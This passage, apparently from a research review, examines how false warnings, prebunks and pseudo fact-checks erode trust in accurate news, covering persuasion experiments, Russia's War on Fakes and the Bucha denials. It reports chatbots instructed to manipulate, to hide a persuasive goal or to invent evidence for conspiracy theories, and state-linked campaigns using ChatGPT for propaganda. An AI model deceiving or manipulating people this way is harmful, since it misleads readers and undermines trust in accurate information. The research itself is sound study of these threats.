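The warning had a clearer effect on trust. Participants rated the article on 11 qualities, such as accuracy, honesty and professionalism, using a five-point scale. The warning lowered the vague article's credibility by 0.59 points. It also significantly lowered the credibility of the accurate and the partly false articles, by amounts that did not differ reliably from the drop for the vague one. Ratings of the video, which the warning did not mention, did not change significantly.

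For comparison, among people who saw no warning, the partly false article scored 0.43 points lower than the accurate one. A one-sentence warning therefore seems to have lowered an article's score at least as much as getting 11 of its 20 facts wrong. Readers noticed some of the errors on their own, but a true warning did not lower their trust significantly more than a false one.

As in Begby's account of evidential preemption, it was reasonable for the readers to heed the warning. They trusted the researchers, who seemed to have issued it and could be expected to know whether the article was accurate.

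The memory test may understate the problem for news readers in general, because these participants had watched the speeches. They could check the article against their own memory, and they retained most of what they remembered despite the false warning. People who read about a distant war or a clinical trial usually have no such memory. But the test covered obscure details, such as how many jobs a new subway line had created, and people may be less likely to lose facts they know well or care about. The test also didn't measure whether participants believed what the speakers had said.

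These warnings came after the article and lacked a refutation, so they were not strictly prebunks. The experiment shows that a false warning can reduce people's trust in accurate news, but not that a false warning given beforehand would make them resist accurate news. A reader warned beforehand might dismiss more of the article, or might read it more carefully and find nothing wrong.

### A recent test with a milder warning

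Smołka and Rubínová looked for the tainted truth effect in a harder memory task. They analysed data from 298 participants in Poland, who imagined themselves as undercover agents and watched videos of four similar surveillance missions. Participants then heard another agent's account of the first mission, which mixed accurate details with false ones. Before the memory tests, some participants read a warning that people's reports of events can include mistakes, with an instruction to rely on their own memory.

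The researchers predicted in their preregistration that warned participants would report fewer of the details that the other agent had repeated correctly. The main analysis did not support this in any of the three memory tests. In the multiple-choice test, participants got on average 1.44 of two such details right with the warning and 1.49 without it. A supplementary analysis using a different statistical model found partial support, but only in the multiple-choice test.

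This result contradicts Freeze and colleagues less than it might seem to, because the warning was true and said only that reports can contain mistakes, not that this one did. The warning also did little good, as warned participants gave no more correct answers than the others and accepted fewer false details only in the multiple-choice test. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the warning may have been too general, and that keeping four similar missions apart was too difficult for any warning to help much. The experiment gives reason to doubt that every warning undermines accurate information, but it does not test a firm and false accusation.

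### Missing experiments

O’Mahony and colleagues describe work by Jolley and Douglas on conspiracy theories about vaccines. When people read only arguments for the theories, their belief rose (d = 0.66). In two experiments, others read the same kind of arguments and then arguments against the theories. They ended up believing the theories somewhat more than the comparison group in one experiment (d = 0.39, not significant) and somewhat less in the other (d = 0.31).

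The opening arguments that O'Mahony and colleagues call an inoculation were closer to ordinary persuasion. Their review describes no warning that a correction was coming, and no weakened version of the correction with a rebuttal. The mixed results therefore provide some evidence about whether the first message has an advantage, but little about whether inoculation can protect a false belief.

A direct test would use a misleading refutation to inoculate people against an accurate argument, then present the argument at full strength. No published experiment appears to have done this with a claim chosen because strong evidence supports it.

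As of early December 2026, there also appears to be no published experiment in which a language model wrote prebunks against true claims and researchers measured how people then responded to accurate information. Nobody has therefore measured how well such prebunks work, how long their effects last, or how they compare with ones written by people.

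## How general warnings affect trust in accurate information

In the experiment with the speeches in Congress, a false warning made readers trust an accurate article less. A sincere warning that fake news is everywhere, or that chatbots make things up, may also lead people to doubt accurate reports. Researchers call this spillover, an effect on beliefs that the warning did not target. By some estimates, false information makes up less than 1% of what people see in the news, so almost all the reports affected by a general loss of trust are true.

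### Discrediting AI before people read it

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a prebunk directed at a source, generative AI, instead of a claim or a technique. In the first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, and the researchers edited it as a malicious user might. The byline named either ChatGPT or an invented human, Alex Kennedy. A control group read about a retiring radio host.

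Some of the people who saw ChatGPT's byline also received one of these texts:

- The source warning, 174 words long, came before the article. It explained that AI systems absorb human biases from their training data and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information when they write.
- The disclaimer came after the article and used ChatGPT's own wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."
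- The trust boost, which came before the article, described the knowledge that AI systems can draw on and the safeguards that companies have built.

Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the economy, such as "lower taxes on corporations and high earners would benefit all of society." They also rated how much they trusted AI-generated content in general.

The source warning lowered general trust in AI, but people who read it relied on the article about as much as those who did not. The disclaimer and the trust boost had no significant effect on trust in AI or reliance on the article. It also made no significant difference whether readers thought a human or ChatGPT had written the article.

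Spearing and colleagues suspected that the warned readers had become suspicious but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. They therefore ran a second experiment, with 620 Americans, and added a 77-word debunking after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. They also used a new article, which contained seven misleading arguments, some with invented experts and statistics, and a longer source warning, which now mentioned fake evidence and people who use AI to deceive.

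The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who read only the ChatGPT article. Most are calculated from the paper's test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| What people received | Fall in general trust in AI-generated information | Fall in reliance on the misleading article |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (experiment 1) | Not significant | 0.07 (not significant) |
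| Source warning (experiment 1) | 0.43 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Source warning (experiment 2) | 0.38 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Debunking (experiment 2) | Not significant | 0.36 |
| Source warning and debunking (experiment 2) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In the second experiment, debunking reduced reliance on the article, while the source warning alone did not reliably do so. The difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that debunking works better. Combining them clearly worked better than using either alone. Spearing and colleagues write that the combination eliminated the article's influence, which is a little too strong. The article had raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the combination removed roughly three quarters of that increase. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero with about 100 people in each group.

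Neither experiment tested how the warning affects responses to accurate AI-generated information, a limitation that Spearing and colleagues acknowledge. Every group that read a ChatGPT article read a misleading one. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated content, so they would presumably trust accurate content less too. But readers who had just learned to distrust AI were still swayed by ChatGPT's article, which shows that general trust is a poor guide to how a particular text influences people. An accurate article might also have kept its influence.

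In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) measured belief in genuine news after a warning about AI. Some of their 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video on how people can make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Its example was a fake report, with a photograph, of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched a video about AI art, and a third watched nothing. All participants then saw four genuine and four AI-generated news items and said whether each event had happened.

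The disinformation video made people more likely to answer that an event had not happened, and the researchers found no sign that this was limited to false items. Viewers did not get better at telling true from false, and accuracy was close to chance in every group. The shift was only about 4 percentage points, but if it carried over to news in which 1 item in 100 is false, people would wrongly reject about 99 more true items for each additional false one they caught.

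The statistical evidence for this shift is not strong. Tulin and colleagues found it in an analysis that seems to treat each person's eight answers as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant. When they calculated one response bias score per person, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). The increase in disbelief after the art video was slightly smaller and not significant, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning about deception mattered or whether any reminder of what AI can do would have had the same effect.

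### Warning that a chatbot may want to persuade

A warning can also concern a speaker's motives. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) wrote a four-sentence warning for people about to talk politics with a chatbot. They warned that language models can sound confident although their answers are not always accurate or balanced. They added that, besides making honest mistakes, the models can have other motives, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may select information that favours one side.

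The researchers tested this warning in two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's existing view, or in a randomly assigned direction if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second study also learned which side the model was instructed to argue for.

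Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). Persuasion was modest without a warning, so this reduction amounted to about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take had no measurable additional effect beyond the general warning. Trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

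Spearing and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a drop in trust but mostly not in persuasion. The wording of the warnings may explain the difference. Spearing's warning described faults that affect everything an AI system writes, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described what somebody might have told a particular chatbot to do. A reader can suspect that one chatbot was given an agenda without thinking less of AI in general. The settings also differed, and people may find it easier to resist a chatbot they can argue with than a page of unfamiliar economics.

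Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also reduced movement towards accurate views. They chose issues on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and left what they call "prosocial persuasion" to future work. At least one of the issues, whether illegal immigration increases crime, is partly factual, so the model would have led some people towards the evidence and others away from it. The published results don't separate the two groups. Trust in AI stayed stable, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show whether people still accept good arguments from a chatbot after reading that chatbots can manipulate them.

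Warnings probably do make honest persuaders less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a GPT-5.6 chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label that identified the chatbot as AI. European law has required this kind of information since August 2026, but almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI anyway. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

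Part of that reaction may have been to dishonesty, since the notice revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its persuasive goal. A health agency that openly wants people to get vaccinated would have no such instruction to disclose, so people might react less negatively to its notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole notice at once, so they cannot tell whether this is the case. They warn that disclosure could make chatbots less useful to governments with something legitimate to explain.

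The closest evidence on how warnings affect trust in accurate information comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points among 132 people who had been told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

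The experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half the standard effect. Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% probability that warned participants kept half the effect or more, so a loss as large as in the political studies is unlikely, but a loss of a quarter is quite possible. Their warning was also milder than Orchinik and Rand's, because it disclosed the AI's aim without suggesting that the AI's information might be biased or selective.

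Results are mixed on whether warnings weaken bad arguments and leave good ones alone. The conspiracy result suggests they might. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, so the evidence seems to have produced most of the original effect, and knowing that a speaker wants to persuade you doesn't refute the evidence. But the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also argued from facts, and disclosure halved its effect. The evidence about conspiracy theories may simply be unusually one-sided.

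### Warning that misinformation is common

Most public warnings concern misinformation as a whole. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, tested what such warnings do to belief in factual news. Their 1,305 American participants read one of these:

- an article containing misinformation, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a small elite controls the news
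- the same misinformation followed by a fact-check
- a warning that misinformation is widespread and threatens people's understanding of the world
- a message that misinformation can do harm but makes up a small part of what people see, and is no reason to distrust all news
- an article about the restoration of a painting, as the control.

Everyone then rated the credibility of four accurate headlines based on real reports from outlets such as CNN and Fox News. People who had read the warning found the headlines less credible than the control group did, as did people who had read the misinformation itself. The fact-check group had read the same misinformation but did not differ significantly from the control group. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that a fact-check makes the threat seem less prominent.

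People who read the message that put the threat in proportion gave higher credibility ratings than those who read the warning, but no higher than the control group. The message evidently avoided the warning's damage to trust.

The researchers showed only true headlines, which made the experiment resemble ordinary news reading, where falsehoods are rare. But without false headlines, they could not measure discernment, or how well people tell true headlines from false ones. The warning may have lowered belief in false headlines even more, which would have made people both more suspicious and more discerning. Tulin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which tips on spotting false news reduced belief in true headlines, but reduced belief in false ones more.

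In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) divided 1,105 Americans into five groups. Two groups read a conventional guide, "How to spot fake news and misleading information", with advice such as to be sceptical of headlines. Two others read a guide to recognising trustworthy information, which added that only a very small share of information is fake and that most regular news can be trusted. Each guide had a general version and a version about the war in Ukraine, with one group reading each. The fifth group read about a Rembrandt painting. Participants then marked eight true and eight false headlines as true, false or "unsure".

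None of the four guides had a significant overall effect on belief in true headlines, belief in false headlines or overall accuracy. For the conventional general guide, the results rule out a drop in belief in true headlines of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. A smaller drop is possible, but the main results give no evidence of one. The task was also hard. For example, 60% of participants marked as false a true headline that crime in the United States was at its lowest level in 27 years.

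In an exploratory analysis, Hameleers and van der Meer allowed the effect of the conventional general guide to vary with people's trust in the media. They report that the guide lowered belief in accurate headlines by 1.26 points on a scale from −8 to 8, but this estimate applies to someone whose media trust is zero. For the average participant, whose media trust was 3.62, the estimated drop is less than 0.2 points. For people with very little media trust, it is around a point. The possible harm was therefore concentrated among people who already distrusted the news, and this finding needs a separate test because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

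It is unclear why the warning in the 2023 experiment caused spillover when the conventional guides did not. The warning was mostly about the threat, while the guides gave readers something to do about it. The measures also differed, and a 100-point credibility scale can record a slight loss of confidence that three answer options miss.

Other evidence suggests that practical advice and fact-checks carry risks too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments on fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism, which Hoes and colleagues had expected to extend to accurate information.

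### A briefing that left belief in true claims unchanged

In contrast to these results, belief in true claims was almost identical with and without a briefing in the "misinformation playbook" study by Guo and colleagues. The playbook is a catalogue of persuasion strategies drawn from fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fear and fabricated information.

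The human experiment compared five conditions. People received a lesson on persuasive strategies, a reminder that such a strategy does not make a claim false, both together (the full briefing), a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. In the lesson, people practised on three claims and received feedback. Unlike an article about the dangers of misinformation, the lesson taught them a specific skill and let them find out when they had used it wrongly.

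A preregistered test ruled out a change in belief in true claims of more than 0.3 standard deviations in any group. The test could not rule out an effect as small as the one Tulin and colleagues found, about 0.08 standard deviations, but there was no sign of one, since average belief in true claims differed by only 0.01 points between groups. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points out of 7. It also raised from 76% to 80% the chance that a person would rate a random true claim above a random false one.

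The study's title claims sharper judgement without cynicism, but for human readers there is stronger evidence for the absence of cynicism than for the sharper judgement. The main measure of discernment improved significantly only on unfamiliar topics. Guo and colleagues measured belief in seven true claims per person, not trust in the news or AI, so their result does not directly contradict the fall in general trust that Spearing and colleagues observed.

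People kept believing true claims just as much when they received the lesson without the reminder, so the reminder cannot explain why they did. The reminder mattered more for language models, as the earlier result for Gemini showed. When GPT-4o-mini rated claims as a simulated survey respondent, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones with no briefing, 1.61 points higher with the lesson, and 2.06 points higher with the lesson and the reminder. The full briefing raised its ratings of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered its ratings of false ones.

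The catalogue can also help people who write falsehoods. When Guo and colleagues gave it to a model that was generating false claims, simulated readers found the claims more believable, with ratings rising from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing the simulated readers lowered the ratings by more than that increase. The test contained no true claims, so the briefed readers could have scored well by doubting everything.

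### Features that may limit spillover

These experiments are hard to compare because both the warnings and the measures differed in many ways. The most consistent contrast is between describing a threat and teaching people how to judge what they read. Belief in accurate news fell after an article about widespread misinformation and, less certainly, after a video about AI fakes, neither of which taught people how to tell true from false. Belief in true claims did not fall after the playbook lesson, which taught people to recognise persuasion strategies, with practice and feedback. Tips without practice had no average effect in Hameleers and van der Meer's experiment but increased scepticism in the work by Hoes and colleagues. That scepticism resembles the response bias in some studies of inoculation games.

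The scope of a warning also seems to matter. Describing all AI-generated text as unreliable reduced trust in all of it, whereas warning that a chatbot might have instructions to persuade barely changed trust in AI. Correcting one misleading article did not significantly reduce trust in AI either. But adding that correction to the warning about all AI-generated text reduced trust more than the warning alone, perhaps because the correction gave readers a concrete example of the unreliability they had just been warned about.

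Putting the threat in proportion looks harmless and may be useful. Van der Meer and colleagues found that it avoided the loss caused by an ordinary warning. Hameleers and van der Meer found no benefit, but their conventional guides had caused no measurable overall loss for it to prevent. The reminder that persuasive language is not proof of falsehood takes only one sentence and clearly helped the language models, so it is worth including when an AI system screens news.

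Even a narrow warning about motives could reduce trust in accurate information, because doctors, election officials and fact-checkers also want to persuade people. To test this, researchers could place Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning before conversations in which the same chatbot argues for a well-established fact with some participants and against it with others. If the warning halves the chatbot's persuasive effect in both cases, it makes people more resistant to true claims as well as false ones.

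## Russian pseudo fact-checks of accurate war reporting

Russia provides a well-documented case, outside the laboratory, of refutations aimed at accurate information. Since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, pro-government channels have presented themselves as fact-checkers and labelled accurate reports of Russian attacks as fakes. Political scientists call this pseudo fact-checking, where a government copies the format of a fact-check to discredit its critics. Most of these checks were false debunks, published after the reports they attacked, but some came before the reports and took the form of prebunks.

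### War on Fakes

War on Fakes opened on the messaging app Telegram on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion. By early May it had more than 700,000 subscribers, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*. It also ran at least seven other Telegram channels, most for particular regions, and websites in six languages. Similar channels had names such as Fake Cemetery and Antifake Z. Their posts copied the look of real fact-checks, with a large red "Fake" stamp and satellite images with points of interest marked.

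DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies disinformation, found that these outlets mixed three kinds of material:

- fact-checks that were true or partly true
- false fact-checks of accurate news
- debunks of "Ukrainian" fakes that Ukrainians had never spread.

There were plenty of real errors to correct. Footage said to show a heroic Ukrainian pilot, the "Ghost of Kyiv", came from a video game, and Ukrainian officials announced the deaths of 13 border guards who turned out to be alive. A channel that corrects errors like these gains credibility it can use when it denies something true.

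The government then promoted the channels to its own audience. The Telegram accounts of the Russian defence and foreign ministries shared 29 War on Fakes stories between March and July 2022, and state television presenters and embassies shared others. DFRLab points out that this also helped the government, because officials could quote supposedly independent analysts to distance themselves from a claim while benefiting from the authority people give to fact-checkers.

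Zanami Pravda ("Defending the Truth"), a related project run by a political movement that Vladimir Putin heads, let users upload supposed Western fakes and offered prizes such as music subscriptions for the best patriotic content. Inoculation researchers would call this an active format.

### The bodies in Bucha

Russian forces left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, around 30 March 2022, and photographs of dead civilians in its streets soon appeared around the world. On 4 April, War on Fakes claimed that the bodies had not been on the roads when the Russians left, and that someone had placed them there afterwards to incriminate Russia.

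The original reports were accurate. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, examined the claim in a review that GIJN republished as *How a Purported Fact-Checking Site Spreads Russian Propaganda*. Satellite images analysed by the *New York Times* show bodies in the streets from at least 11 March, when Russian forces held the town. Footage of Russian soldiers executing civilians there emerged later.

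War on Fakes added on 5 April that the bodies changed position between photographs. This was true of at least one body. Ukrainian soldiers had moved bodies because they feared the Russians had mined them, and the authorities were taking the dead away for burial. A sceptical reader who compared the photographs would have confirmed the discrepancy, but would have needed reporting from the town to learn the innocent explanation.

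The example complicates the argument that refutations of true claims are easy to expose because they lack evidence, since War on Fakes drew a false conclusion from a piece of genuine evidence. Its output as a whole was easier to fault. PolitiFact reviewed more than 380 of its English-language checks and found them full of falsehoods, some of which contradicted each other. In March, War on Fakes wrote that there were no pregnant women in the maternity hospital that Russia had bombed in Mariupol, but in April it mentioned pregnant women in the maternity ward. Readers notice such contradictions only if they remember or compare the articles, and the channel published 21 on Bucha alone, five of them on one day.

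### Debunks of claims nobody had made

On 3 March 2022, an official of the pro-Russian separatist administration in Donetsk tweeted a video that showed the same explosion twice. The captions said that Ukrainian propagandists had presented the footage as a Russian missile strike on Kharkiv, when it really showed an arms depot blowing up in 2017. The captions were right about the date and place of the explosion. But there is little or no evidence that anyone had circulated the "Ukrainian" version, as ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation* explains.

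ProPublica and researchers at Clemson University found more than a dozen videos of this kind, with over a million views on Telegram. Searches found no earlier copies of the supposed fakes, and none of the videos cited an example of one in circulation. In two cases, the file's metadata showed that the maker had used a single clip twice, so the same person had produced both the fake and its debunk.

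These videos closely resemble inoculation messages. Each contains a weak example of the opposing message (old footage with a false caption), a refutation, and a warning that Ukrainian media deceive people in this way. The stronger opposing message is the genuine footage of missile strikes and wrecked Russian vehicles that viewers might see later. Patrick Warren, who co-leads the Clemson group, thinks the aim was to make Russian speakers doubt such footage. He says this doesn't require anyone to believe a particular story, because it is "sufficient to make people uncertain as to what they should trust".

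A prebunk can use an invented example and still be honest. Claude's election prebunks also contained made-up news items, but those used no real names and represented rumours that were already circulating. The Russian videos accused real opponents of a deception that their makers had staged themselves.

War on Fakes also published at least one clear forewarning, which gave readers a reason to dismiss footage that did not yet exist. Soon after the invasion, an article predicted that Hollywood producers gathering in Poland would cross into Ukraine to film more misleading scenes. It also claimed that the actor Sean Penn was using a documentary as cover for the same work.

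The checks on Bucha and on the Mariupol hospital were reactive. Martin Innes, a security researcher at Cardiff University, told the news agency AFP that states such as Russia typically use these techniques to deny what an adversary is already claiming (The Moscow Times, 2023). However, some people can encounter a check before the report it disputes. Russia had blocked the BBC and Facebook, so some television viewers probably heard that the Bucha photographs were staged before they saw any of them. A check on one event can also prepare people to doubt reports of another. Readers who believed the claim in March that models had posed as victims in Mariupol had an explanation ready for Bucha in April.

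How well the pre-emptive messages worked is unknown. ProPublica and Clemson counted views and did not measure what viewers later believed.

### An experiment in wartime Russia

*It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth* (Zavadskaya and Alyukov, 2026) provides better evidence on pseudo fact-checks that people see together with the report under attack, from a preregistered online experiment inside Russia. The paper describes a pensioner who told interviewers in 2022 that he could easily spot fakes. His example was "Busha or Bucha or wherever it might be", where he thought the way the bodies lay gave the deception away, an argument he had kept from the pseudo fact-checks.

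The experiment took place between 26 September and 2 October 2023 and had 2,949 participants from every region of Russia. They were younger, better educated and more urban than the population, and over 62% said they supported Putin. Everyone read a realistic Telegram post from an invented news channel called "Our Town". The posts varied in two ways:

- The topic was either a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia.
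- The slant was either critical or supportive of the government. On the missile attack, for example, the critical post blamed the Russian government for the destruction and the supportive one blamed Ukrainian air defence.

The treatment groups also read a second post that called the first one disinformation. Debunks of critical news imitated War on Fakes, and debunks of supportive news imitated Provereno, an independent Russian fact-checking outlet. Both kinds of debunk used images, links and words such as "fake" and "truth". Participants then rated how credible the news post was, how much they trusted the media, and how much they blamed Russia, Ukraine and the West for the war. They also rated how much they agreed that the conflict was too complicated to say clearly who was to blame.

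| Outcome | Effect of adding a debunk |
|---|---|
| Credibility of the news post, average of all four debunks | −0.25 |
| Credibility of the critical post on the missile attack | −0.47 |
| Credibility of each of the other three posts | −0.16 to −0.24 |
| Trust in the media | Not significant |
| Blame for Russia, Ukraine or the West | Not significant |
| "Too complicated to say who is to blame", all participants | +0.15 |
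| The same statement, critics of Putin | +0.36 |

The blame items were scored from −2 to 2. The paper gives the credibility scale as 1 to 4 in one place and −2 to 2 in another, so the largest effect is between 12% and 16% of that scale's range.

Debunking therefore worked for both sides. The debunk about the missile attack that imitated War on Fakes had a significantly larger effect than any other, including the independent-style one on the same subject. Zavadskaya and Alyukov suggest that it appealed to national pride by presenting criticism of the attack as an insult to Russia. They used only one post of each kind, so they could not test this against other explanations, such as one debunk being better written. The debunks also displayed more likes than the news posts, which may have made them slightly more persuasive.

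The experiment did not cleanly test false refutations against true reports, because Zavadskaya and Alyukov based the news posts on real events but rewrote them to suit the design. They told participants so at the end. The experiment does show that a refutation in the style of War on Fakes makes a critical report less credible. Freeze and colleagues had found a similar loss of credibility when they falsely warned readers about an accurate article.

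General trust in the media did not change, but broad statements about disinformation lowered it in a separate Russian survey experiment that Zavadskaya and Alyukov analysed for comparison. This difference fits the earlier evidence that general warnings about misinformation spread doubt more widely than corrections of a single story.

### Uncertainty and blame

Russians who do not want to take a position on the war often say that everything is complicated and that nobody knows the whole truth. Debunks made participants more likely to agree with such a statement. The increase was significant only among critics of the government, however Zavadskaya and Alyukov identified them. It was 0.43 points among critics of the ruling party, United Russia, and 0.27 points among people who distrusted television.

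Simple confusion would probably have affected undecided people most. Zavadskaya and Alyukov therefore favour another explanation, based partly on Lisa Wedeen's research on the civil war in Syria. Blaming the government is risky in Russia and can feel like betraying one's country, so conflicting claims give critics an excuse to avoid making that judgement. The experiment did not measure such motives, and they call the explanation tentative. They also considered whether critics were hiding their views from the survey. If so, posts that criticised the government should have produced more evasive answers than posts that supported it, but they did not.

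The paper's summary goes further than these results in two respects. It attributes the uncertainty to pseudo fact-checking, but the significant estimate averages all the debunks, half of which imitated independent fact-checkers. An honest correction may have given critics as good an excuse as a dishonest one. The two debunks about the war also each fell just short of significance on their own (p = 0.055 and p = 0.073).

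Reading one post once did not measurably reduce how much participants blamed Russia for the war, although the summary also describes uncertainty as preventing critics from blaming the government for its policies. Critics did become more willing to agree that responsibility was unclear, which could weaken opposition over time. The blame questions covered only the war, so they cannot show whether debunks about inflation protected the government's economic record.

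### Pro-government media in Hong Kong

A government can also try to protect its supporters with a steady supply of friendly commentary. *Countering the Counterpublics* (Lee, 2021) uses inoculation theory to explain how this may have worked in Hong Kong. In the early 2010s, online alternative media gave the government's critics there a place to express their views. The government's allies responded by setting up websites and social media pages such as Speak Out Hong Kong, which spread arguments against the pro-democracy protests of 2014 as they happened. Lee reasoned that people who followed these outlets would learn arguments against the alternative media, which would then influence them less.

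He tested this in January and February 2018 with a telephone survey of 806 residents aged 18 to 70. People who saw more alternative media trusted the Hong Kong and Chinese governments less and supported democratisation more. If pro-government outlets inoculated their audience, these links should have been weaker among people who saw a lot of pro-government content.

In the whole sample, they were not significantly weaker for any of the five measures of political attitudes. Lee had also predicted that the pattern would be clearer among older people, who were more conservative on average and newer to online politics. Among the 496 respondents aged 40 or over, pro-government media weakened the link for trust in each government and for an index of conservatism, but not for views on democratisation or the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Alternative media made no significant difference to trust in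 the Hong Kong government among older people who saw pro-government outlets more than rarely. The effects were small, and adding them to the statistical model explained less than 1% more of the variation in attitudes.

The survey is correlational, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that one kind of media blocked the effect of the other. People who already trusted the government may have looked at alternative media without taking them seriously. Lee acknowledges that people choose their media, but argues that this alone does not easily explain why the link disappears specifically among users of pro-government outlets.

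The case for inoculation has other gaps. Lee did not examine whether the pro-government outlets refuted anything, ask respondents what counterarguments came to mind, or record which outlets they had seen first. Ordinary persuasion by the two kinds of outlet, in opposite directions, could produce a similar result. He also did not measure whether the alternative media were accurate, so the survey is more about resistance to political opponents than resistance to facts.

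### Language models in state campaigns

Russia has since set up an international organisation for pseudo fact-checking, the Global Fact-Checking Network. According to DW, the Russian foreign ministry presented the network in April 2025 as an answer to what it called biased Western fact-checkers. Euronews (2025) reports that the founders include the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog. Zavadskaya and Alyukov link ANO Dialog, a non-profit close to the Kremlin, to War on Fakes.

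One of the network's checks accused the Norwegian broadcaster NRK of lying when it reported that ChatGPT advances Russia's interests. Maiquel Rosauro, writing for the fact-checking agency Lupa, points out that the check left out the basis of NRK's report, an investigation by the company NewsGuard which found that a Moscow-based network had fed Russian propaganda into Western AI tools.

The head of TASS has said that the network uses AI to identify false information and its sources. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) treats this as a statement of intent, not as independent evidence that such a system works. The statement also concerns finding claims, not writing refutations. A 2026 slide presentation by ANO Dialog Regions, a sister organisation of ANO Dialog, gives more detail. It lists AI models for detecting deepfakes and cloned voices and for transcribing recordings,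 along with plans to improve them, but no model that writes refutations.

Investigations of covert campaigns show that state-linked groups do use language models to write, mostly for other purposes:

- More than 3,600 automated accounts posted over 316,000 AI-generated comments in Telegram channels for occupied parts of Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Digital occupation*.
- Users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write posts and batches of comments that appeared under apparently unrelated accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes.
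- A Russian operation that promoted a supposed research institute used ChatGPT for advertising posts and for replies to real users, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

OpenAI's earlier report describes the cases closest to refutation. One operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader detained in Argentina, generated posts that criticised *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on him. Another, probably run from Russia, produced an article that accused Western leaders of targeting South Africa with disinformation. Both attacked a source, but OpenAI does not describe either as a fact-check or a prebunk.

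None of these accounts documents a state campaign that used a language model to write refutations of accurate reports, but one could easily have gone undetected. OpenAI can observe only the use of its own models, and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement told ChatGPT that police teams ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models, on their own systems.

AI has already helped pseudo fact-checkers less directly. Asmolov describes how fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government cited AI-altered photographs of protests as proof that the protests were staged. As with the bodies in Bucha, they used a correct observation about an image to support a false conclusion about the event.

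Faster writing might add little to a campaign like War on Fakes, which published five articles on Bucha in one day, months before ChatGPT was released. A language model could be more useful for comparing each new check with earlier ones and removing the kind of contradictions that PolitiFact used to discredit the campaign's checks.

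## The same models arguing for and against conspiracy theories

War on Fakes had to make false conclusions convincing, while the reporters it attacked had evidence for theirs. If evidence gives honest writers an advantage, a language model should be more persuasive when it argues against a falsehood than when it argues for it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 3,996 American adults. The chatbots tried to change people's minds rather than inoculate them, so the results are only indirect evidence about prebunking.

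### Persuasion in both directions

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model restated it in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They chose theories about the Kennedy assassination, the Moon landings, the origin of COVID-19 and many other subjects. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the restated theories as false and 2% as true.

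A chatbot then argued for the theory to a randomly chosen half of the participants and against it to the other half. In every experiment except Study 3, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

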